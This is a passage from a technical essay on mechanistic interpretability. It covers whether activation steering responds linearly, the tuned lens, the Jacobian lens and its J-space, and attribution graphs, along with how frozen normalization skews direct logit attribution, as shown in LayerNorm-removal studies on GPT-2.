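where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each direction in the mixture at that point, and t₁ and t₂ are the amounts needed alone. A linear response, or any response that depends on a quadratic function of the push, would give p = 2. Random directions gave about 2 and concept directions about 2.3. The difference is consistent, but it is small in practice: at p = 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5 percent larger than at p = 2. In their example from Gemma-2-9B, adding a "poverty" and a "female" direction together produced a continuation about a homeless woman.

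A curved response to steering can be consistent with linearity. Across eleven models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that most of the relevant tokens first gain and then lose probability as steering strength rises, while the probability of the target concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve. They had predicted both shapes from a simplified model in which the logits are exactly linear in steering strength and the softmax alone produces the curvature. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise derives log-odds that shift in proportion to steering strength, assuming that concepts are nearly orthogonal directions.

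Reversing the sign of a vector is a better test. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports that a strength of +5 raised Gemma 4's loyalty score on a moral questionnaire by 5.7 points. If the response were proportional, a strength of −5 would have lowered the score by 5.7 points, but it raised it by 1.0. The vector was built from a single pair of sentences, so the result may reflect a poor vector more than the model. Still, proportionality also fails outside a limited range in other work. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) rejects a proportional response in its own fits, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that trait expression peaks at low to moderate strengths and then declines, while coherence falls throughout.

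The most direct measurements come from patching, in which an analyst replaces one activation with its value from another prompt and records the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the difference δ between the two activations by the gradient, which assumes that the output responds linearly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the leading error is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mostly from the network downstream. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component and almost uncorrelated with it, which fits Hewitt's claim that the problem is how later writes change. But correcting for curvature in five small steps cut the error by up to 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, so a large part of the nonlinearity is smooth enough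 to approximate this way.

The accuracy of the linear estimate varies widely between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and true patching effects in two robot-control models and found a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. An auditor who validated the method on GR00T N1.7 and then relied on it for π0.5 would have learned almost nothing about π0.5. Attention can cause some of these failures. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that a head that gives a token a very small weight w will not attend to it much until the token's score rises by about log(1/w), which is about 7 for a weight of 0.001. Before that rise, the gradient is too small to indicate how much attention would increase.

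### What would settle the point

No measurement can overturn Hewitt's claim about guarantees, because an additive architecture does permit almost any response. His guess that residual connections nevertheless make additive edits work remains open. To test it, researchers could train networks on the same data to the same loss, some with ordinary residual connections and some with weakened ones. They could then add v, 2v, −v and pairs of vectors to each network and compare how far the logits depart from proportionality. None of the studies above makes this comparison. Removing the connections entirely would be hard, since deep networks train poorly without them, but researchers could compare ordinary networks with designs such as Kimi K3's Attention Residuals, whose layers do not share a single running total.

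If the networks responded equally linearly, additivity would not help explain why steering works. If the ordinary residual networks stayed much closer to proportional at the strengths analysts use, the architecture would give analysts a reason to expect an additive edit to work before trying it. However, the gap between the two robot models suggests that each model would still need its own check.

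## The case for a linear account with corrections

Analysts can accept Hewitt's main point and still defend a linear description of the residual stream if they correct for three problems with the raw stream. The normalization divisor changes with every write, so they hold it at its recorded value. The middle layers do not share the output's format, so analysts fit a map from each layer to the last. No dictionary of features reproduces the stream exactly, so they keep whatever the description misses as a separate error term. These corrections come from running the trained model on text rather than from additivity, so analysts have to test them on that model.

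### Training a translator for each layer

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last. It often works near the end of a model and produces word fragments earlier on. The tuned lens, a method from 2023, adds a trained translator at each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U Norm(A h + b))

Here h is the stream at the chosen layer, and A and b are a d-by-d matrix and a vector specific to that layer. They define an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A and b to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens reduces to the logit lens when A is the identity matrix and b is zero.

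*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens predicted the next token best at every depth, but this made it worse at showing what the stream held along the way. On one prompt, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens put "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the layers, because its translator had learned in training to predict the answer from early clues. The logit lens showed Mars and then red, although it gave only fragments before 58 percent.

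In the first third of the model, the translator's matrix A stays close to the identity, and Gurnee and colleagues traced nearly all of the difference from the logit lens to the bias b, which is the same for every input. An early readout from the tuned lens can therefore predict the output better than the logit lens without containing more information about the prompt.

### Freezing the model on one prompt

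Circuit tracing is the method that produces attribution graphs. Its main obstacle is the nonlinear function inside each MLP block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a way around it using transcoders, the trained substitutes for MLP blocks described earlier. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one:

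a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(l) approximates the MLP block's output y(l). JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ and y, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

The largest version for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures are 30 million features, 235 active and 21.7 percent error. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. They excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80 percent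 confidence.

Because this match is loose, they build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their recorded values, and add the error y − ŷ back at every layer and position. The local model then reproduces the original outputs exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

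Freezing makes influences add up. An earlier feature s with activation a_s contributes a_s w(s→t) to a later feature t, where w(s→t) is the total weight of all the linear routes from s to t through residual connections and frozen attention heads. These contributions, with those from the input tokens and the error terms, sum exactly to t's input before its threshold. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an edge. The error terms appear as nodes without inputs, so an analyst can't trace an influence back past them.

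Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph ends at error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that an analyst can trace back to tokens. Suppose a token reaches the output through three links in a row, and at each link 20 percent of the input comes from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

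On one example prompt, a graph built from cross-layer transcoders scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while one built from per-layer transcoders scores 0.78 and 0.37. The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the gap in replacement probably comes from the length of the paths. On another prompt, the average path from token to output has 2.3 links in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. The completeness and replacement scores are for full graphs. To make a graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues usually cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten, which lowers completeness by about 20 percent.

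Shorter paths can also hide steps the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph merges the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, so it doesn't show this reinforcement. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* reports the same problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. There, a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same outputs, and the usual sparsity penalties can encourage this. A transcoder can therefore have a higher replacement score but represent the model less faithfully. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen note that the first open-source library for attribution graphs used per-layer transcoders and added cross-layer ones later, so graphs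 of open models may differ in this respect.

Perturbing activations tests the frozen description more directly. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the local model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The gap widened with each further layer, and the error grew much faster in the size of the effect than in its direction. The researchers suspect the frozen divisors are responsible. In the earlier one-neuron example, if the divisor had been frozen at 7, the doubled vector would have raised the activation to 4.14 instead of 1.71.

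The graphs do better at ranking influences. Across pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. An auditor can reasonably use a graph to choose which features to test, but should not rely on it to predict how much the output will change.

Freezing attention also leaves out part of what an analyst may want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends at "Aunt". Their graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the attention heads attended there, which is the whole mechanism of an induction head. On a multiple-choice question, it shows that the model copied the letter of the correct option, but not how the model identified that option as correct. They say this makes their graphs "essentially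 useless" in many cases.

Error nodes can be just as damaging. One test prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, and nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show where the model's refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the reason a feature is inactive explains the behaviour. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress a feature for being unable to answer. If they suppress it by mistake, the model may invent an answer, and the default graph will not show the feature that should have prevented this.

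### Averaging the derivative

An attribution graph describes one prompt exactly and says nothing certain about the next. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, makes the opposite trade. It gives each layer one fixed linear map that is not exact on any prompt. Gurnee and colleagues define the map as an average derivative:

J(l) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)]

Here h(l, t) is the stream at layer l and token position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. E averages over both positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. The result is a d-by-d matrix that estimates how a small change at layer l shifts the final stream. To read a middle layer, an analyst applies this matrix before the usual last steps:

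J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U Norm(J h))

The derivative for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer before the end because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier. Under RMSNorm, the division in the last step does not affect which words score highest, since it scales every word's score by the same factor.

The logit lens is the J-lens with J set to the identity matrix. At a single position, each block multiplies the derivative by I + ∂f/∂h, where f is the block's write. Multiplying these factors out gives the identity plus terms for how the later blocks respond. The logit lens keeps only the identity, which comes from the architecture. The J-lens also includes the other terms, which it estimates by running the model. This is consistent with Hewitt's view that the architecture alone does not justify a method.

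A toy case shows the effect of averaging derivatives over prompts. Suppose the stream at layer l is (1, 0), the second coordinate is the output direction for "spider", and a later neuron copies the first coordinate into the second on half of all prompts. The derivative of the second coordinate with respect to the first is 1 on those prompts and 0 on the others, so the average is 0.5. The logit lens leaves the vector at (1, 0) and gives "spider" a score of 0, while the J-lens applies the average derivative and gets (1, 0.5), so "spider" appears in its readout. However, the derivative is not 0.5 on any prompt, and if the neuron added to "spider" on half of the prompts and subtracted from it by the same amount on the other half, the average would be zero.

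Gurnee and colleagues average the derivative over passages because a derivative from one prompt mixes the words a vector generally makes the model more likely to output with the vector's particular effects on that prompt. Averaging keeps the general tendency. A few passages are enough, since a lens built from only ten beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on their tests.

Those tests used six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known but hidden word, one that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked the hidden word higher than the other two lenses on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions that chain two facts. On those questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the hidden word changed the output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either other lens. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting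 the model's next token.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), an outside review that Anthropic invited, suggests why a derivative works better than a trained predictor. A predictor learns what the model will probably represent at the end, given what it represents now, so it also picks up everything that later layers tend to compute from the current representation. A derivative measures what a tiny increase in one direction would change. The increase is too small to trigger the further processing that a strong signal would, so the readout stays closer to what the stream already contains.

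The review also reports that when Gurnee and colleagues computed the derivative only for the current token, the J-lens did just slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the improvement came from including later tokens. A model that has just read "Michael Jordan" may be likely to mention basketball soon, but not as the next word, and the logit lens predicts only the next word. This weakens the case for translation between layers, since the success of the full J-lens does not show that the logit lens fails mainly because layers use different formats. However, according to the review, Gurnee and colleagues still found the single-token version easier to read than the logit lens before the last layers, where their tests may be less sensitive.

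The difference also appears in a small open model. The community article *J-Space* (2026) applies both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranks first in the J-lens readout at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

### A small part of the stream

The J-lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction, given by a row of W_U J. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these J-lens vectors can together span the whole stream, and writing an activation as a sum of them proves nothing by itself. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. J-space is not a linear subspace, because when k is 25, the sum of two vectors in it may need up to 50 J-lens vectors and so fall outside the set.

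The number of J-lens vectors active at once was estimated by adding vectors to an approximation of the activations until the next one helped less than a random direction would. The median was about 25 in the middle layers and near zero in the first third of the model. At that number, the J-lens vectors never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes this as less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. *J-Space* points out that the figure is neither a share of the stream's dimensions nor a measure of how much information it holds.

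The small J-space part of the stream has a disproportionate effect on some tasks. For each of many concepts, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the stream just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in the result. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

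They scaled both parts to the same length before the swap. The J-space part has 6 or 7 percent of the variance, which makes it only about a quarter of the vector's length, so scaling strengthened it by nearly four times relative to the remainder. The result therefore shows that the J-space part has more effect than the remainder at equal length, but not how much of the model's ordinary behaviour it accounts for.

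A second experiment gives better evidence of a shared route. It used questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact, such as the identity of a country. Swapping the J-space part of that fact's representation changed the answer to match in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their normal levels, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6 percent of trials. Most of the remainder's effect therefore depended on later layers writing the new concept into the J-space.

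Other tasks bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The stream must also hold the passage's language in some other form that the J-lens does not pick out.

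If the J-space is a shared channel, many blocks should be able to read it. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP block and measured the size of its output. They scaled the results so that a random direction typically scored 1. J-lens vectors scored about 10 in the middle layers, while the output directions of individual neurons stayed near 1. They also compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and directions from neurons in a neighbouring layer. The share of neurons whose closest match was a J-lens vector rose from about 15 percent in early layers to 60 to 65 percent in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that in some parts of the network, J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many connections as ordinary patterns.

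Part of this advantage is built into the method. J-lens vectors come from the derivatives of later layers, so they are biased towards directions that later layers respond to. But that alone would not explain why the response stays near 1 in the first third of the model. The evidence from attention is less direct, but it includes a test on the running model, in which Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1 percent of middle-layer heads that best copy J-lens vectors from one position to another. At the worst-affected layers, 67 percent of the top 25 words in the J-lens readout remained, compared with 86 percent when they switched off randomly chosen heads. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

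Readouts in the first third of the model are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether this reflects the model or a failure of the lens. An experiment without the lens suggests something in the model does change at that depth. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. In early layers, the stream changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38 percent depth, it stayed close to one country as the proportions changed, then switched sharply to the other.

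The switch coincides with the start of readable J-lens output, which supports treating that depth as a real boundary. The switch also limits how far the linear description applies. A derivative measured on either side of it would be close to zero and would not reveal the jump, as with the plateaus that Shinkle and Heimersheim found in GPT-2 Large.

### What the J-lens misses

Swapping one J-lens vector for another often fails. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and numbers, each meant to change the answer to a simple question, such as what a country's capital is. The expected new answer came first in 76 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, and swaps between numbers in none of 48. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that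 don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

One reason for such mismatches is that the lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word w they averaged the stream over passages in which w was about to come next, then computed

t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

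where μ(w) is that average, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the stream over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. A result called Stein's lemma links this to the J-lens. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution and the chance of saying w depended only on the stream at that position, the formula, without λ, would give the average derivative of that chance, up to scale. Real activations meet neither condition. The template lens handles longer words well, but like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the final answer too early.

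Even with a perfect vocabulary, a readout would not show how concepts relate. For example, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that eight is the number of legs. Some readouts in the middle layers make no sense to humans, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. They also cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space, so an auditor cannot treat a concept's absence from the readout as evidence that the model is not using that concept.

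*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that models have some shared space for intermediate results, but doubts that all of its reported properties will hold in other models. The review describes the J-lens as a rough approximation to that space and expects it to miss some concepts and report others that are not there. These errors are likely to affect interventions more than readouts, because an analyst who adds an imperfect J-lens vector also adds its error.

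A partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, described in the same review, gives some support to this caution. The J-lens worked on prompts in several languages and on prompts with typing errors. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, though the reviewer thinks mistakes in the set-up or a weaker model could explain that. On questions that chain two facts, swapping the intermediate fact changed the answer, as it had in Claude, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. The intermediate swap may have worked only because the directions for the two facts, for example France and Paris, are so similar that changing one also changes the other. Gurnee and colleagues ruled this out in Claude by showing that swaps of the intermediate took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. Without that comparison, a successful swap does not show that the model used the intermediate fact.

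## Does normalization spoil the crediting of outputs to components?

Direct logit attribution and attribution graphs both rely on frozen normalization. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a widely used trick. Freezing the normalization doesn't change the recorded run's outputs, but it leaves out how each component's write changes the normalization divisor and so rescales what all the others contribute.

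### One divisor for every component

Suppose the final stream is r = (6, 8) and normalization scales it to length 1. The length of r is 10, so the unembedding receives (0.6, 0.8). A token whose unembedding row is (1, 1) then scores 1.4. One component, c, writes (6, 0), and everything else adds up to (0, 8). Frozen normalization credits c with 6/10, or 0.6.

Removing c changes the stream to (0, 8), so its length falls to 8 and the token's score becomes 1. The score drops by only 0.4 because the smaller divisor raises the contribution of everything else from 0.8 to 1.

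| | c = (6, 0) | The rest = (0, 8) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen credit | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Drop in score after removal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The frozen credits add up to the score but do not predict the effects of removing components. Those effects do not add up to the score, so no set of credits here can both match them and sum to the score.

If S is the divisor before removal and S′ the divisor after it, the two measures differ by

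removal effect − frozen credit = (undivided score of the rest) × (1/S − 1/S′)

In the example this is 8 × (1/10 − 1/8), or −0.2. The frozen credit is therefore least reliable for a component that changes the stream's length a lot but contributes little to the token in question. The credit can also have the wrong sign. If c is (6, 1) and the token's row is (0, 1), c gets a credit of 0.1, but removing it raises the score from 0.8 to 1.

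Frozen credits are more reliable for comparing two tokens. Dividing two scores by the same positive number never changes which is larger, so (ignoring biases) frozen credits correctly predict whether removing a final-stream component would reverse the tokens' order. They don't correctly predict the size of the gap between the scores, and therefore the model's confidence.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks the rescaling as the least severe of three sources of error in direct attribution, at least for heads in early layers. The other two are later attention heads, which amplify or cancel a write, and MLP blocks, which transform it. The paper argues that the divisor is about the same for all heads at a given step and so does not affect their ranking. This is true when credits are computed with the divisor held fixed, because they all share it. Ranking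 components by the effect of removing them can still give a different order, because each removal changes the divisor by a different amount.

### Self-repair through the divisor

Researchers first encountered this effect as a puzzling result of ablation, which means switching off a component to see what it does. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is ablated, another layer compensates. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that some of this self-repair does not require a later layer.

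They replaced the output of a single head with its output on unrelated text, then compared the fall in the correct token's logit with the head's frozen credit. If a head has a credit of 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. When nothing but the final normalization comes after the head, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δcredit

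The toy case gives (10/8 − 1) × 1.4 + (10/8) × (−0.6), which is 0.35 − 0.75, or −0.4 as before. The first term is the repair, which comes from the smaller divisor amplifying the logit that was already there.

In Pythia-160M, the attention and MLP blocks in each layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer. Any repair must therefore come from the divisor. Rushing and Nanda examined one such head on the 2 percent of tokens where its credit was highest. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with output from other text, on 99 percent when they used the head's average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. They suggest that components often write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the residual vector. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit even though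 the head's credit was positive, a sign error like the one in the toy case.

Their estimate of the effect's size, about 30 percent, is rough. They describe it in one place as a share of a head's direct effect and in another as a share of all self-repair. They also capped each token's value between 0 and 100 percent because the raw ratios were often extreme. They call the figure directional, and it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

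Much of the remaining repair comes from later neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and erase less when that output is removed. In Llama-7B, the most important such neuron made up for 10 percent of one head's credit in over 40 percent of cases. Janiak and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation between attention heads.

Rushing and Nanda advise analysts to avoid substituting zeros, or to freeze the divisor during ablation as well. Freezing the divisor brings ablation results closer to the frozen credits, but it does so by ignoring how the divisor would really change. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compared small transformers with and without RMSNorm on arithmetic tasks. The qualitative patterns were the same, but ablations separated the components more clearly in the models without RMSNorm, which hints at how much normalization can blur ablation results.

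### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

Removing the division is a more drastic way to find out what it does. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) did this for GPT-2 Small, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The method replaces each divisor with a constant, its average over many tokens, which makes the whole step linear.

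Replacing every divisor at once breaks the model. When Heimersheim tried it, the loss either stayed far above 20 nats or became undefined (NaN). Both projects therefore removed the normalizations gradually, fine-tuning the model between removals on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data.

For GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues began with 20 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They then removed the normalization before each MLP block, from the first layer to the last, one every two steps. They next removed the normalizations that feed the attention queries and keys, then those that feed the values, and at step 104 the one before the unembedding. Fine-tuning continued to step 300, or about 157 million tokens. An extra loss term penalized differences in the stream's size between positions, so that the same constant could be used at every position. Even so, the loss spiked after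 some removals, and gradients sometimes exploded, most often during the removal of the value normalizations.

To separate the cost of removal from the effects of fine-tuning, they also fine-tuned each model with its normalization intact. The table gives the loss of each model without LayerNorm, in nats, above that of the better of the original and the fine-tuned control:

| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered | The Pile |
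|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.067 | +0.086 | +0.040 |
| Medium | +0.025 | +0.096 | +0.142 |
| Large | +0.014 | +0.081 | +0.218 |
| XL | +0.025 | +0.025 | +127.8 |

The Pile is a broad collection of text that includes code and legal documents. The filtered version leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

Apart from one alarming entry, these increases in loss are small but not negligible. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Heimersheim roughly estimates that a gap of 0.05 in GPT-2 Small is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million, and would not expect anyone to accept that in a production model.

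### How far the credits were off

Baroni and colleagues then measured the error in direct logit attribution. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the frozen credit with the true direct effect on the correct token's logit, which they calculated by subtracting the head's write from the final stream and recomputing the normalization. Across 1,000 sequences, the average error was 49 percent of the average true effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 66 percent. It was 58 percent in the fine-tuned control and 0 in the model without LayerNorm.

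The zero follows from the construction because nothing nonlinear remains between the final stream and the logits, so the 49 percent is the main finding. The errors were not consistently proportional to the effects, so a single factor cannot correct them. The 49 percent may overstate the harm because it concerns one token's logit. Adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can still count as an error, which is why Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit first.

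This error is also easy to avoid. An analyst with access to the final stream can subtract each component and normalize again, as Baroni and colleagues did, but the resulting effects no longer add up to the logit.

Neither calculation includes a component's effects through later blocks. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) gives an example from a study of sign errors in mathematics. Some late heads in a Gemma model had zero direct credit, yet ablating them changed how strongly the model favoured the wrong sign, because they acted through later MLP blocks.

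Attribution patching, which relies on gradients, covers later blocks, and normalization was a plausible source of its errors. Lengthening the residual stream vector without changing its direction leaves the normalized stream unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small must choose the correct name from two. They measured how much removing LayerNorm improved the estimates at each layer, with positive values meaning smaller errors. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so these errors must come mainly from other nonlinearities.

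### Neurons that act through the divisor

Since the final division rescales all logits together, a model can use it to adjust its confidence. Suppose the toy stream has a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores, so that it is (6, 8, 0), and two tokens have the unembedding rows (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0). Their logits are 6 and 8, and if they are the only tokens, the second has a probability of 88 percent. If a neuron then writes (0, 0, 24), the stream's length rises from 10 to 26, the logits fall to about 2.3 and 3.1, and the second token's probability drops to 68 percent. Under frozen normalization, this neuron gets no credit for either logit.

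Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work this way, which they call entropy neurons after the measure of how spread out a model's predictions are. Later work also calls them confidence neurons. They looked in the last MLP block for neurons with large output weights but a nearly equal effect on every logit. In GPT-2 Small, these neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions, and the unembedding maps those dozen to nearly zero.

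To test the mechanism, they set neurons to their average activation and measured the change in loss, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons, freezing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Freezing therefore seems safe for most single neurons, probably because their writes barely change the stream's length. An attention head's write can be much larger, which may be why Baroni and colleagues found such large errors for heads.

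In the clearest example, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. Induction heads make the model very confident on the copy. When they capped one confidence neuron's activation at its average over the first 100 tokens, the entropy on the copy fell by as much as 70 percent, which shows that the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Ablating an induction head lowered the neuron's activation, so the neuron responds to the repetition that these heads detect.

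This hedging makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses on wrong ones. In one passage, GPT-2 Small confidently predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduces the resulting loss.

Stolfo and colleagues found confidence neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. They also describe token frequency neurons, which change confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is, rather than through the final divisor. These neurons act on the logits directly, so frozen attribution can detect them.

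Removing LayerNorm confirms the role of its divisor. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest confidence neurons lowered entropy by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. Baroni and colleagues found the same neurons with the same large weights in the version without LayerNorm, but ablating them there changed neither entropy nor loss.

That version was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.034, compared with about 0.019. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

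The loss of confidence neurons doesn't fully explain why removing LayerNorm hurts performance. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three confidence neurons in the fine-tuned control for GPT-2 Small, the control's entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

In GPT-2 XL the overconfidence nearly disappears. Calibration error rises only from 0.022 to 0.025, and the model without LayerNorm is less confident than the fine-tuned control. Ablating the top three confidence neurons in the original XL also had the opposite effect to the one in smaller models. Results from one model can't show whether larger models depend less on this mechanism or XL changed less because its fine-tuning used a lower learning rate.

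### Logits without a ceiling

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL has an average loss on the Pile of 130 nats, far worse than uniform guessing, but its median loss is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the high average to 3 of 10,000 sequences: a legal opinion, a piece of code, and a software licence followed by code. In each, the failure began just after a line break, when the next token was a form feed, a tab or another line break. These combinations did not occur in the fine-tuning data. The failure then spread to ordinary words later in the sequence, some with losses above 100,000 nats.

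LayerNorm limits the size of every logit, which would prevent losses that large. When it is removed, an unusual input can make the residual stream, and therefore the logits, arbitrarily large.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, explain why training also pushes logits upward when the final normalization is missing. Suppose the unembedding is applied directly to the stream, and two tokens have logits of 6 and 8. If the second is correct, doubling the stream raises its probability from 88 to 98 percent and lowers the loss. With normalization, doubling the stream leaves the logits unchanged. They prove that without the final normalization, a small gradient step on the final stream lengthens it whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, an effect they call "logit chasing".

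Their method removes normalization gradually during training. Each normalization becomes a mixture,

g · γ ⊙ h / RMS(h) + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ h

where c is a constant, γ̃ is a learned vector, and g falls smoothly from 1 to 0. All the selected normalizations change together, which shows that the removal does not have to go one layer at a time. On small models of 1 to 30 million parameters that learned from simple children's stories, removing every normalization except the final one raised the loss by about 0.7 to 1.5 percent. Removing the final one too gave 0.8 to 1.8 percent, after the researchers excluded one failed run. That version needed an extra loss term that holds the size of the final stream to a fixed target. Without it, the logits grew rapidly.

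The extra term in Baroni and colleagues' method is weaker because it compares the size at each position with the current batch average. That average can drift, so the term does not stop all positions from growing together. Logit chasing could therefore explain some of the overconfidence in GPT-2 Medium. If it does, that part is a side effect of the removal procedure, and a fixed target would reduce it.

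### Dispensable or not

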